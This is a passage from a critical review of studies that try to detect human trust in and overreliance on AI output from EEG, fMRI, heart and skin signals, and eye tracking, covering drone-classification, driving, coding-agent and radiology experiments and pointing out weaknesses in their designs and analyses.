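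Each participant worked with four versions of the system on four separate days, in four trials a day of about 11 minutes each. For each person, the researchers trained the model on three trials from each day and tested it on the fourth, repeating this 20 times with a new random split. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the slider ratings. A simpler model that also followed trust over time, but allowed only linear relationships, reached 0.49, and one that treated each moment separately reached 0.36. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.123 for the full model and 0.128 for the linear one, which was not a significant difference.

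A correlation of 0.60 is the best continuous result in this group of studies, but it may partly reflect the study design. Participants used each version of the system on a separate day, so the test trial always came from a day that was also in the training data. EEG recordings vary from day to day, partly because the cap never sits in exactly the same place. The model could therefore have identified the day from the EEG and predicted the person's usual rating for that day's system. The person's average rating for that system and the last position of the slider would be fairer baselines, and neither requires EEG. The published tests also used EEG from later in the trial to refine each estimate, which a live detector couldn't do, though Qin and colleagues point out that the model can run on past data alone.

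The most useful features included slow activity over the front of the head, where blinks and eye movements also produce strong signals. Qin and colleagues tried to remove the eye signals with a standard filtering method, but some may have remained.

The model predicted trust ratings, but the researchers did not test whether it predicted when people would accept a wrong classification. They suggest that future work combine the ratings with measures of reliance and decisions to intervene. An experiment like this could provide the data needed, since participants agreed or disagreed with individual classifications.

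### Following a misleading AI

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) is the experiment closest to automation bias. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a landscape from a simulated drone. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if an AI had classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had 2.5 seconds to judge for themselves whether the object was a target, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half the blocks took place in near-darkness to make the task harder.

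When the AI was wrong in the dark, individuals were right 43.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues calculated that a majority vote among eight people would have been right 42.6% of the time, since members who make the same mistake can't correct one another. When the researchers replaced people's answers with labels predicted from their EEG, the eight-person teams were right 68.3% of the time.

Each person did the task alone, and the researchers later combined the recordings into every possible team, including all 24,310 groups of eight that can be drawn from 17 people. They describe more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, but these reuse a small set of real ones. Judging from the published accuracies, the AI was wrong on about one trial in six, or roughly 25 of the 150 trials in the dark, so the 17 people made about 425 real decisions when the AI was wrong. Their statistical tests compare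 thousands of overlapping teams, so the very small probabilities the researchers report do not show that the result would hold for another 17 people.

Baker and colleagues used EEG mainly to recover the right answer. For each person, they trained a classifier to predict whether a decision was correct from brain activity in the first 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared. Because the task had two options, predicting that one answer was wrong also meant predicting that the other was right. A detector of overreliance would instead have to warn that someone was about to follow wrong advice. Baker and colleagues suggest prompting people to think again when their answers conflict with their EEG. Their results are team accuracies, which don't show how many wrong acceptances such a warning would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

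When the AI was right, the majority of eight people was also right 99% of the time. The overall results imply that using EEG in place of people's answers lowered this to about 96%. If these accuracies stayed the same, the EEG method would make a team less accurate overall whenever the AI was wrong on fewer than about one trial in ten.

Confidence ratings, which require only asking people a question, did nearly as well as EEG across all the trials in the dark. Teams of eight that weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence were right 91.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the EEG method. Combining the two gave 93.3%. When the AI was wrong, the ratings raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.4%, almost half the improvement from EEG.

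The 68.3% figure may be too high. Baker and colleagues used separate training and test data to choose features and settings, but they then applied each person's final classifier to all of that person's trials, apparently including those used to train it.

Its confidence scores were also a poor guide to its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, confidence and accuracy correlated at −0.24, and accuracy was highest, at about 68%, where confidence was very low. The team method gives the most weight to the most confident classifiers, which makes little sense if they are the least accurate. People were right on only about 31% of the trials in the lowest confidence band, so a classifier that always predicted a mistake would have scored about 69% there.

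### The claimed signature of giving in

Baker and colleagues also describe a brain signature of automation bias. They averaged the EEG around the button press at three electrodes over the front of the head. The average showed a sharp deflection when people overruled the AI's wrong advice and a flatter curve when they followed it. The researchers call the flatter curve "executive collapse" and interpret it as a failure of the brain's conflict monitoring.

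This would be an important finding, but it rests on averaged curves, with no statistical test of the difference. An average can also look flat when individual responses aren't, because peaks and troughs partly cancel out if the deflection comes slightly earlier on some trials and later on others. The timing may simply vary more in people who follow advice.

There is also no comparison with people accepting correct advice. They have no conflict to resolve, so their curves may be just as flat. If so, the signal would detect acceptance of any advice, right or wrong.

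The researchers also claim that the brain registers the truth even when the person gives the wrong answer. When people followed wrong advice, the response at the back of the head differed between targets and non-targets. But the AI was wrong on all of those trials, so every target had a blue marker and every non-target a red one. The difference could therefore be a response to colour. One could separate the two explanations by comparing these responses with those from trials where the AI was right and the colours were reversed.

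It is also unclear where the classifiers' useful signal came from. Baker and colleagues say in one passage that the best features in the dark came from frontal and motor areas, which they take as a sign of mental effort, but elsewhere they say that the classifiers relied almost exclusively on areas at the back of the head. The experiment gives researchers good reasons to look for a signature of mistaken reliance, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

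### Blood flow and other kinds of machine

EEG shows when the brain responds, but not very precisely where. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely by measuring changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Because the person has to lie in a scanner, fMRI can help researchers understand trust but can't monitor anyone at a desk. The portable alternative, fNIRS, measures blood oxygen only in the outer part of the brain.

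In *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, Hopko and Mehta (2021) reviewed eleven studies that varied people's trust in a machine and recorded their brain activity with EEG or fMRI. The EEG studies that varied the machine's reliability generally found stronger activity in the less trusted condition around the top of the head, slightly forward of the centre. The fMRI work also identified an area there that helps plan movements.

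That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the reviewers included only studies that reported which locations varied with trust, a criterion that could exclude experiments that found nothing. They also describe most of the studies as exploratory or pilot work, with small samples in tightly controlled settings.

The findings may not transfer to other machines either. Most of the studies used decision aids or similar software. When researchers varied something other than reliability, such as the likely return on an investment the machine recommended, the locations of the brain responses were less consistent. Hopko and Mehta warn that the usual responses may show only the effect of reliability on trust, and say it is unknown how well the results generalise across kinds of automation. People also judge the same reliability differently in different settings. An accuracy of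 90% might be acceptable in a diagnostic aid but not in a self-driving car.

Two accounts of the same experiment appear to disagree on the direction of the effect. According to Hopko and Mehta, de Visser and colleagues found that stronger activity went with lower trust. Stites and colleagues describe the experiment as linking a larger error positivity with higher trust. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the response. A detector built with the wrong sign would warn the most sceptical reviewers instead of the most trusting ones.

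Two of the fMRI papers in the review, by Goodyear and colleagues, show why trust and reliance need separate tests. Participants received advice they believed came from a human or a machine. The two advisers were equally reliable and received similar trust ratings, but participants followed the human's advice more often. Brain activity also differed between the two advisers. A detector trained only to reproduce trust ratings would have missed the difference in behaviour.

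None of the eleven studies used fNIRS, though Hopko and Mehta recommend it because it can locate brain activity better than EEG and costs relatively little. But the blood-oxygen response it measures is so slow that the responses to successive outputs would overlap if a reviewer approved one every five seconds.

### Writing essays with ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded EEG from 54 people while they wrote essays, and compared those who used ChatGPT with those who did not. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity (how strongly activity at one site is statistically related to activity at another) across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling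 what they had written. The study was not designed to detect trust, though people may take its findings as evidence that brain recordings reveal overreliance.

The researchers coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement and reported that it persisted when ChatGPT users later wrote without help. But the evidence about a lasting effect on the brain comes from the last session, which had only 18 participants (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026), a third of an already small sample.

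Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the sample size, the EEG methods, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures. They also question whether others could reproduce the analyses. These criticisms matter especially for connectivity, because an EEG recording yields so many possible connections. For example, 32 electrodes form 496 pairs, which gives 1,984 connections to test across four frequency bands. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 99 of them would appear significant by chance if the researchers made no correction for multiple comparisons.

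Even a perfectly reliable drop in connectivity would not show that anyone had accepted wrong output. People who write with ChatGPT do different work from people who write alone. They may spend more time reading and less time planning sentences or searching their memory, so their brain activity should differ too. Someone who lets the assistant draft a paragraph and then carefully checks each claim could show less of the activity involved in composing without overrelying. A writer could also be deeply engaged while working alone and still repeat a false claim that ChatGPT had supplied earlier.

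Comparing people with and without ChatGPT can't separate these cases, because people without it can't overrely on it. Researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with one another. They could plant a false date in the suggestions given to one group, record EEG while people read it, and test whether connectivity differs between those who keep the date and those who correct it. A second group would see the correct date in the same sentence. If connectivity were just as low when people in that group kept the date, low connectivity would indicate that people accepted the assistant's text, whether or not it was wrong.

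## Heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and combined sensors

Unlike an EEG cap, a watch can record a person's pulse all day without getting in the way. Some researchers therefore try to infer trust from arousal, the body's general level of alertness. They reason that people who trust a machine feel less stress and make less effort, so their hearts should beat more calmly, their hands sweat less and their pupils stay narrower. But people can be calm for many reasons besides trust. Detectors that combine several sensors have higher reported accuracy, although the results don't show that the heart and skin signals add much.

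### From trust to a calmer body

The argument assumes that trust lowers stress or effort, and that lower stress or effort changes the signal. The effect of stress on the signal is well established. Stress triggers the fight-or-flight response, which makes the heart beat faster and more evenly and makes the hands sweat. At rest, the heart slows and the time between beats varies more. If trust lowers stress, it should therefore go with a lower heart rate, higher heart rate variability and lower skin conductance.

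Whether trust lowers stress depends on the task, and much of the evidence that it does comes from vehicles. *Persona-PhysioSync AV*, a paper on monitoring people in self-driving cars, describes an experiment in which people rode the same route with a human driver and an automated one. They reported more trust in the human, and their skin conductance was consistent with their ratings. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, cite a study in which drivers with more trust had lower skin conductance and checked the road less. They also cite one in which both trust and mental workload affected skin conductance, so either could have caused a change in the signal.

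Kohn and colleagues recommend heart and skin measures mainly for stressful tasks, where trusting the machine would bring real relief. People sitting in a car they distrust, for example, have good reason to be afraid. Someone reviewing an AI summary of a contract is in no danger, so a loss of trust may barely affect their pulse.

### Many states, one reading

A reviewer who has a slow pulse, dry hands and narrow pupils while approving a piece of code could be in any of at least five states.

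| Reviewer's state | Why arousal is low | Overreliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated trust | The assistant is reliable and little is at stake | No |
| Complacency | The reviewer has stopped worrying about errors | Yes |
| Boredom | Nothing on the screen holds their interest | Possibly |
| Fatigue | They are getting sleepy | Possibly |
| Skill | They can check this kind of code with little effort | No |

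High arousal is just as ambiguous. A reviewer's heart may be racing because they have found something suspicious, or because they are late for a meeting and approving everything without reading it. Coffee or climbing stairs can also raise heart rate.

Pupil size also responds to light, so switching to a dark code editor widens a reviewer's pupils whatever they think of the assistant. Even in Cheung and colleagues' controlled study of music recommenders, pupil size reflected participants' surprise at a song but not which recommender they trusted.

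Arousal also drifts over a session, so it may seem to track trust if people relax while they come to trust a new assistant. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, name relaxation, novelty, learning and boredom as effects of this kind. Heart rate varies with the time of day, so comparing a reviewer's readings from Monday morning and Friday afternoon could mislead an employer.

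Researchers can remove some of this variation by recording people at rest and subtracting that reading from the ones taken during the task. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded a 45-second baseline before most trials. A baseline largely corrects for the time of day and for lasting differences between people, but not for workload or interest, which change during the task.

### Kohn and colleagues' verdict and later reviews

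In 2021, Kohn and colleagues judged that skin and heart measures of trust "remain exploratory" and would probably never correlate more than moderately with trust. They advised against using either as a primary measure until researchers had validated them further. Attempts to measure trust in automation from heart rate variability had found little success. Heart rate had worked in an experiment on accidents in a self-driving car, but only as part of a composite measure. The researchers expected people who trusted the car to show a smaller jump in heart rate during the accident.

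Later reviews have not overturned this judgement. Li and colleagues are more favourable, reporting that lower skin conductance goes with more trust in automation, but they cite only one study. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes heart and skin signals as useful but incomplete evidence, and says they depend on context and need to become more accurate. It cites accuracies of 68% for heart measures and 69% for skin conductance, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often trust occurred in the data.

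Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) sound more optimistic in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*. They had scientists rate the quality of the research behind each trust measure and military pilots rate how well it would suit their work. They recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 with caution and rejected six. But these totals include questionnaires and behavioural measures, so they are not an endorsement of physiological measures in particular. The researchers also say the measures still need testing in operational settings.

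Reviewers now mostly recommend combining signals instead of asking whether one is good enough. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review covering 30 years, describes a move from single indicators to designs that combine self-reports, behaviour and physiology. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* argues for using several signals because no single one is perfectly reliable.

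### Body signals and AI-written health information

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information through Behavioral and Physiological Sensing* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most relevant tests of physiological measures in people reading AI output. Forty people each read 12 answers to health questions, half written by health professionals and half by GPT-4. A label attributed each answer to a professional or an AI, and half the labels were false. After each answer, participants filled in a 13-item trust questionnaire. Sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance, skin temperature, gaze and pupil size.

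None of the heart, skin conductance or temperature measures correlated significantly with trust, but several gaze measures did. People who trusted the answers more looked at the label for longer, and their eyes moved around less in the area where they gave their ratings.

The result for body signals is weaker than it sounds, because Sun, Ma and colleagues averaged each person's data before calculating the correlations. They therefore tested whether calmer people are more trusting, not whether a person becomes calmer when reading something they trust. Also, with 40 people, a correlation below about 0.3 would not have reached significance.

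The comparison between labels did test changes within a person, and it gave little support to the arousal argument. People trusted answers labelled as AI slightly less than those labelled as human (3.67 against 3.80 out of 5). If distrust causes stress, their heart rate variability should have fallen with the AI label, but it rose. Their skin temperature also rose. The researchers interpreted the rise in heart rate variability as a sign of less stress, but the rise in skin temperature as a possible sign of more. Neither rise would remain significant after a standard correction for the 18 tests of body signals.

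Pupil size also went against expectation, since people with more trust had wider pupils when looking at the label. This may have nothing to do with arousal. Average pupil size differed greatly between conditions for the label but hardly differed for the health text. That could happen if the software recorded a zero for anyone who never looked at the label.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether trust was high or low, using leave-one-person-out testing. The best accuracy was 73% with gaze alone and 72% with gaze and body signals together. Adding body signals did improve predictions of the exact trust score, raising the variation explained from 25% to 35%. Body signals may therefore carry some information about trust that gaze doesn't, but the benefit depended on whether the researchers were predicting an exact score or a high/low category.

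Some of the gaze measures that correlated with trust came from people looking at the questionnaire area while they gave their ratings. A classifier that used these measures would have had information unavailable to any workplace detector. The researchers also checked the GPT-4 answers against the professionals' answers before the experiment and planted no errors, so the results can't show whether any signal accompanies belief in a wrong answer.

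### Why combining sensors could help

Combining sensors works best when they make different mistakes. If three detectors were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 78% of the time. But a worrying email may speed up the heart, make the hands sweat and widen the pupils at once. If all three detectors always went wrong together, the vote would be right only 70% of the time.

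Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size all respond to arousal, so they are likely to produce many of the same errors. Combining one of them with gaze tracking is more promising than combining them with each other, because gaze shows what a person is looking at and an arousal measure might show how much effort they are putting into it.

Three experiments have tested such combinations. Ayoub and colleagues recorded skin conductance, heart activity and gaze from people in a driving simulator, who played Tetris until the car issued a request to take control. One group received eight genuine requests. In the second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms. In the third, the car issued no request for four of the eight hazards. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The false alarms did not significantly lower trust, so the researchers trained their classifiers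 only on the other two groups.

Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas (2021), in *Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology*, compared EEG, skin conductance, heart activity, gaze and facial muscle activity. Their 31 participants played a game in which they could use a joystick to take over from a self-driving car as it met 52 obstacles. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, fNIRS and gaze from 12 people doing a version of the satellite-monitoring task that Qin and colleagues used for their EEG model. The participants were asked to rate their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings over four days.

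| Study | People in the model | Label | Test data | Result | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | 37 | Trust rating of 5 or more | One tenth of the pooled ratings at a time | 81.6% accuracy | 78.3% |
| Ajenaghughrure and colleagues | 30 | Joystick not used | 20% of the pooled obstacles | 80.5% accuracy | About 57% |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | Trust rating from 0 to 1 | One trial in six from every session | 64% of variation explained | 0% |

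The simple guess is the most common answer or, for Rindfuss and colleagues, the overall average rating.

The driving result comes from XGBoost, a classifier that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It was the most accurate of five classifiers, but its accuracy was only about three percentage points higher than predicting "trust" every time. Its F1 score was 89.1%, compared with 87.8% for always predicting "trust".

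The published figures imply that XGBoost labelled about 90% of all the ratings as high trust, including more than two-thirds of the low ones, so an alarm for high trust would have been on nearly all the time. With equal numbers of high and low ratings, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the sensors did carry some information. Part of that information may have reflected fright, because a driver whose car has just missed a hazard is likely to have a faster pulse and a lower opinion of the car, even if trust itself has no effect on the pulse.

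### Which sensor did the work

In the driving game, EEG alone predicted reliance with 79.8% accuracy, and adding the other four signals raised this to 80.5%. The test set contained about 312 obstacles, so the gain is about two more correct predictions. Thirteen of the 14 features in the combined model came from EEG and the other from skin conductance. Used alone, facial muscle activity was 61.6% accurate, skin conductance 56.7%, heart activity 56.5% and gaze 55.4%. The heart and skin classifiers had an AUC of 0.50 because they predicted reliance every time.

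The EEG may not have detected trust either. Ajenaghughrure and colleagues analysed the four seconds after each obstacle appeared. People who took over began moving the joystick after four seconds on average, so many of the recordings must include the movement or the preparation for it. Seven of the 13 EEG features came from electrodes over brain areas that control movement. A classifier that detects a hand starting to move will predict joystick use well, but too late to be of much help.

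The four-second window also put slower signals, such as skin conductance and heart rate variability, at a disadvantage, and the researchers suggest that these signals might do better with longer windows. They averaged the eye tracker's standard outputs, such as the position of the right eye, but didn't measure what people looked at. The results show that heart, skin and gaze signals were poor predictors of a quick takeover, but they don't show that these signals would fail in slower work.

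*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* tested classifiers that predicted whether people would trust an AI's health advice or a human's. The test set had only 12 decisions, and a test that small can easily make an extra sensor look useful. Between six and three seconds before the decision, the face classifier got ten right, the skin classifier nine, and the combination ten. Predicting "AI" every time would have got eight right.

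Adding skin conductance to facial data raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87. Eight people had trusted the AI and four the human, which gives 32 pairs with one person from each group, so the improvement came from ranking about three more pairs correctly. Another type of classifier got 11 of the 12 decisions right from facial data alone.

Rindfuss and colleagues didn't test which of their six sensors the model needed. The model also used information that didn't come from sensors, including questionnaires about people's background and records of their clicks. When the researchers fitted the model to all their data, the selection procedure kept 69% of the measures based on clicks and the task, 56% of the background measures and between 27% and 44% of those from each sensor. These shares don't show how much each measure contributed, but they make it unsafe to credit the sensors with the result. The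 candidate measures also included people's own ratings of how much they had relied on the system, which a live detector couldn't use because people gave them only after each trial.

### Testing on new people

None of the three larger models has a published accuracy for people outside its training data. In the driving study, each person contributed about 60 ratings, and the researchers do not report keeping each person's ratings together when they divided the data. The selected features also included maximum heart rate and heart rate variability, which differ greatly between people at rest and could have helped the classifier identify individual drivers.

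Rindfuss and colleagues separated training and test data more strictly in time, by holding out whole trials and choosing the model's features without them. But the held-out trials came from the same 12 people on the same days, and they acknowledge that the model does worse on people who were not in its training data.

The model could have identified each participant from the background questionnaires alone. With 12 people, a model of this type can reproduce each person's average trust exactly from 11 suitably varied answers, and this one kept 14 background measures. Some participants gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones, so these averages would explain part of the variation without any sensor. As with Qin and colleagues' model, a fairer baseline would be each person's average rating from the other trials that day.

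### Trust ratings and takeovers as labels

Ayoub et al. and Rindfuss et al. predicted trust ratings, not acceptance of wrong output. Rindfuss et al. also used people's agreement with the system to help predict their trust, the reverse of what an overreliance detector has to do.

Ajenaghughrure and colleagues came closer to measuring overreliance by using a behaviour, whether people left the car in control. But they gave the same label to leaving a competent car alone and failing to stop a dangerous one, so even a detector that predicted the label perfectly could not identify which drivers were making a mistake.

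To test whether extra sensors help, researchers could train the same classifier with and without each one, then compare the versions on new people's responses to seeded errors. They should also count the people for whom a sensor fails. Ayoub and colleagues lost 15 of their 74 participants to sensor or simulator faults, and Sun, Ma and colleagues had usable skin conductance data from only 34 of 40. If each of six sensors worked for 95% of people and failed independently, all six would work for only about 74% of people. Rindfuss and colleagues consider it unrealistic to wear all six at work, and suggest one or two may eventually be enough.

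## Testing the measures on people who review AI output

A sensor that tracks trust fairly well may still fail to show that someone is about to approve a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this in their coding experiment by recording people's gaze, pulse and typing while an agent gave them planted errors. The gaze and heart data were of little use, although the researchers measured both rather coarsely. Studies of radiologists and of people checking AI-written sentences have used finer measures, but these have a different problem, which is that people often look straight at what they miss.

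### Six tasks with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues recruited 44 people, used six for a pilot and dropped two whose sessions were incomplete. The other 36 each worked on six short Python functions with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent error that passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the error was visible because the checks failed and a comment explained what was wrong.

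The silent errors were plausible. One function kept the first status a machine had reported instead of the latest, and another left people off the list for any class after their first. Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, and they were usually confident about the programs where they had missed an error.

Each participant did one task of each kind, saw the results, and then did three more. The order varied, so some people got a visible error before a silent one. Overall, people repaired about 40% of silent errors whether or not a visible one came first. But they repaired 12 of the 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible one, and only 1 of the 11 that had a correct task in between.

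The researchers call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. If alertness does fade that quickly, a good test of a sensor is whether its vigilance signal is stronger in the task right after a visible failure than in the next task.

### Heart, gaze and time

None of the watch's heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished the three kinds of task, or errors people repaired from errors they missed. They didn't even distinguish the tasks with visible failures from the others, though people had an obvious reason to react to those failures.

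Averaging may have hidden the reaction. If someone's heart beats 10 beats per minute faster for ten seconds after a failed check, the average over a six-minute task rises by only about 0.3 beats per minute. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that whole-task averages can obscure brief changes, and they recommend matching recordings to particular events and building a separate model for each person.

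The experiment was also small for this purpose, with 28 repaired and 43 missed errors. Even if every task counts as independent, it had only about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Gaze looked more promising in the pooled data, but the pattern didn't hold among the 16 people who repaired one silent error and missed the other.

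| Measure | Errors repaired | Errors missed | Difference within the 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | 7.4 higher when they repaired the error |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 | Not significant |
| Average size of saccade | 7.1° | 8.4° | Not significant |
| Own rating of thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 higher when they repaired the error |

One explanation for the reversal in fixation rate is that skilled programmers tend to have steadier eyes and also repair more errors, so the pooled figures partly reflect programmers' skill rather than how carefully they worked. The result for the thoroughness rating held within individual participants, but they gave the rating after the task, when those who had found an error already knew they had.

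Time on task was a better marker of repaired errors than gaze, though partly because a repair itself takes time.

People also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they repaired an error (62%) than when they missed one (43%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. But the difference could mostly reflect the longer time people spent on tasks where they repaired the error. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.1 minutes of typing and 6.7 minutes without it on those tasks, compared with 3.3 and 2.5 minutes on tasks where they missed the error. Typing time was similar in both cases, so a longer task would have a higher share of pauses whatever the reason for its length.

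These figures suggest that people didn't spend most of the extra five minutes typing a repair. But they could have asked the agent for one, and waiting for it would count as time without typing. A fairer test would compare everyone at the same moment, such as two minutes after the automatic checks first passed, and leave out those who had already found the error. The experimenters logged these events, so they could probably run that comparison on the existing data.

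A time limit would also have to suit the task. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task, less than on any other, and nine of 12 repaired its error. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, but only one of 12 repaired its error. An alarm for anyone who finished within seven minutes would probably have sounded more often on the refund task, which people reviewed best.

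### Where checking broke down

Most people who missed an error had checked something. To find out where their checks failed, Dissanayake and colleagues coded 216 messages to the agent and the examples people ran by hand, and combined these with the activity logs. They traced each attempt through five stages: checking at all, checking a relevant risk, producing evidence that could reveal the error, interpreting it, and fixing the code.

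The counts cover all 43 missed errors. The last column is an inference about what a sensor or log might add. The experiment didn't test it.

| Where the attempt failed | Missed errors | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 | An activity log |
| Ran only generic checks | 23 | Gaze, if the person never looked at the relevant requirement or line |
| Checked a different risk | 5 | Gaze, with the same condition |
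| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 | Gaze could show whether they looked at the result, but not whether they understood it |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 | The person already knew |

A generic check might mean rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. Almost any sensor would record someone doing this as active. An eye tracker could help most in the 28 attempts where people ran only generic checks or examined the wrong risk. It is unclear whether it would have helped here, because the published gaze results describe eye movements over a whole task, not which lines people looked at.

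People recognised the error in 31% of attempts in the first round and 54% in the second, although they went beyond the automatic checks about equally often (92% and 91% of attempts). They apparently improved because they aimed their checks better and understood the results. A sensor that measured only whether someone was making an effort could have missed this improvement.

The stages could also serve as training labels for a detector, although assigning them takes work. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time. A detector trained on such labels would reflect some of the researchers' disagreements.

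### Where programmers look in AI-written code

Other researchers have recorded which parts of the code programmers look at. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of AI coding tools, cites Al Madi (2022) to support the claim that people tend to overestimate how reliable AI-generated code is. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) combined eye tracking with a log of what developers did in their code editor. Developers often didn't recognise that a language model had written the code unless someone told them. Those who knew did better at validating and repairing it.

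If knowing the source helps reviewers, their gaze might show why. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises two relevant studies. In one, by Tang and others, knowing that AI had written the code led developers to search more and to look back and forth between code and comments more often. In the other, an experiment by Bertram and others, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-generated. That shift could be a sensible way to check the machine's work, or a way to avoid reading it.

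Khojah and colleagues then isolated the effect of the label. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same segment had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the result.

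Participants fixated longer on segments labelled as AI-generated, by up to 60% for more complex code. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Part of the extra time may have come from the label itself, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some as requirements to check the code against and some as documentation.

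The label didn't change the length of saccades, the eye's quick jumps from one point to another. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as a sign of more thorough inspection. In the coding-agent experiment, however, the link between shorter saccades and repaired errors was no longer significant when each person was compared only with themselves. Saccade length may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular person has become less thorough.

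The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment shows that what people believe about who wrote the code changes how long they look at it, but it can't show whether looking longer helped them find the faults. It may have, since Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs.

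*An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes a comparison that could help separate trust in AI from trust in any helper. Its 37 participants each worked on two bugs in a large open-source project, with help from either another person or GitHub Copilot. To test a detector of overreliance, researchers would also need the helper to give some wrong advice, so that they could compare the gaze of people who followed it with the gaze of people who didn't.

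### Radiologists and correct AI marks

Medical images suit eye tracking because researchers know where the tumour is and can tell whether someone looked at it. In the 2025 paper *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer. The radiologists first read the images without AI. At least 52 days later, they read them again with a commercial AI system, which showed an overall risk category immediately and marked suspicious areas if they clicked a button.

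The radiologists were more accurate with the AI, with an average AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.93 without it. They looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the areas with cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Reviewers can therefore look at less of an image and still perform better, at least when the AI is usually right.

Gommers (2026) also classifies the missed cancers by type of error in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment. In a search error, the radiologist never fixated on the area with the cancer. In a recognition error, they fixated on it for a second or less. In a decision error, they looked for longer but still didn't recall the woman for further tests.

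With the AI, 8.7% of missed cancers were search errors, 20.5% were recognition errors and 70.8% were decision errors. Without the AI, the figures were 12.7%, 30.1% and 57.2%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An alarm that sounded when a reader had not looked at the cancer would have caught fewer than one in ten of the misses in the AI-assisted readings, even if it had been given the cancer's location.

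The experiment didn't test how radiologists respond to wrong AI output, since the AI had an AUC of 0.99 on its own and put no cancer in its low-risk category. It put four cancers in the intermediate category, and the radiologists recalled those women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. This drop is consistent with automation bias, but four cases are far too few to establish it, and the researchers didn't analyse gaze separately for those cases.

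In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) did show radiologists wrong output. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lung nodules, supposedly drawn by an AI. On 36 of the images, the researchers had left a nodule unmarked, put a box in the wrong place, or both. But they compared gaze only on the 96 images where the box correctly marked a nodule, so their eye-tracking results can't show overreliance either.

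On those images, the boxes led people to look at the nodule sooner and for longer. The radiologists also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs with the boxes than without them, whereas the mammogram readers had covered less of the breast with AI. The order of the sessions may explain this difference. The mammogram readers worked without AI first, while the radiologists viewing lung images worked with the boxes first, and both groups searched more of the image in the earlier session. Order can't explain why people looked longer at marked lesions, because that happened in both experiments.

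False boxes affected the three X-ray readers very differently. On 12 images with no nodule, one reader was right twice when a false box was shown and seven times when it wasn't. The other two were right 11 and 10 times with the box, and all 12 times without it. The first reader was also the fastest, taking a median of 5 seconds on correctly marked images, compared with 13 and 15 seconds for the others. Timing alone would have identified the same reader as eye tracking, but one reader out of three is only anecdotal evidence.

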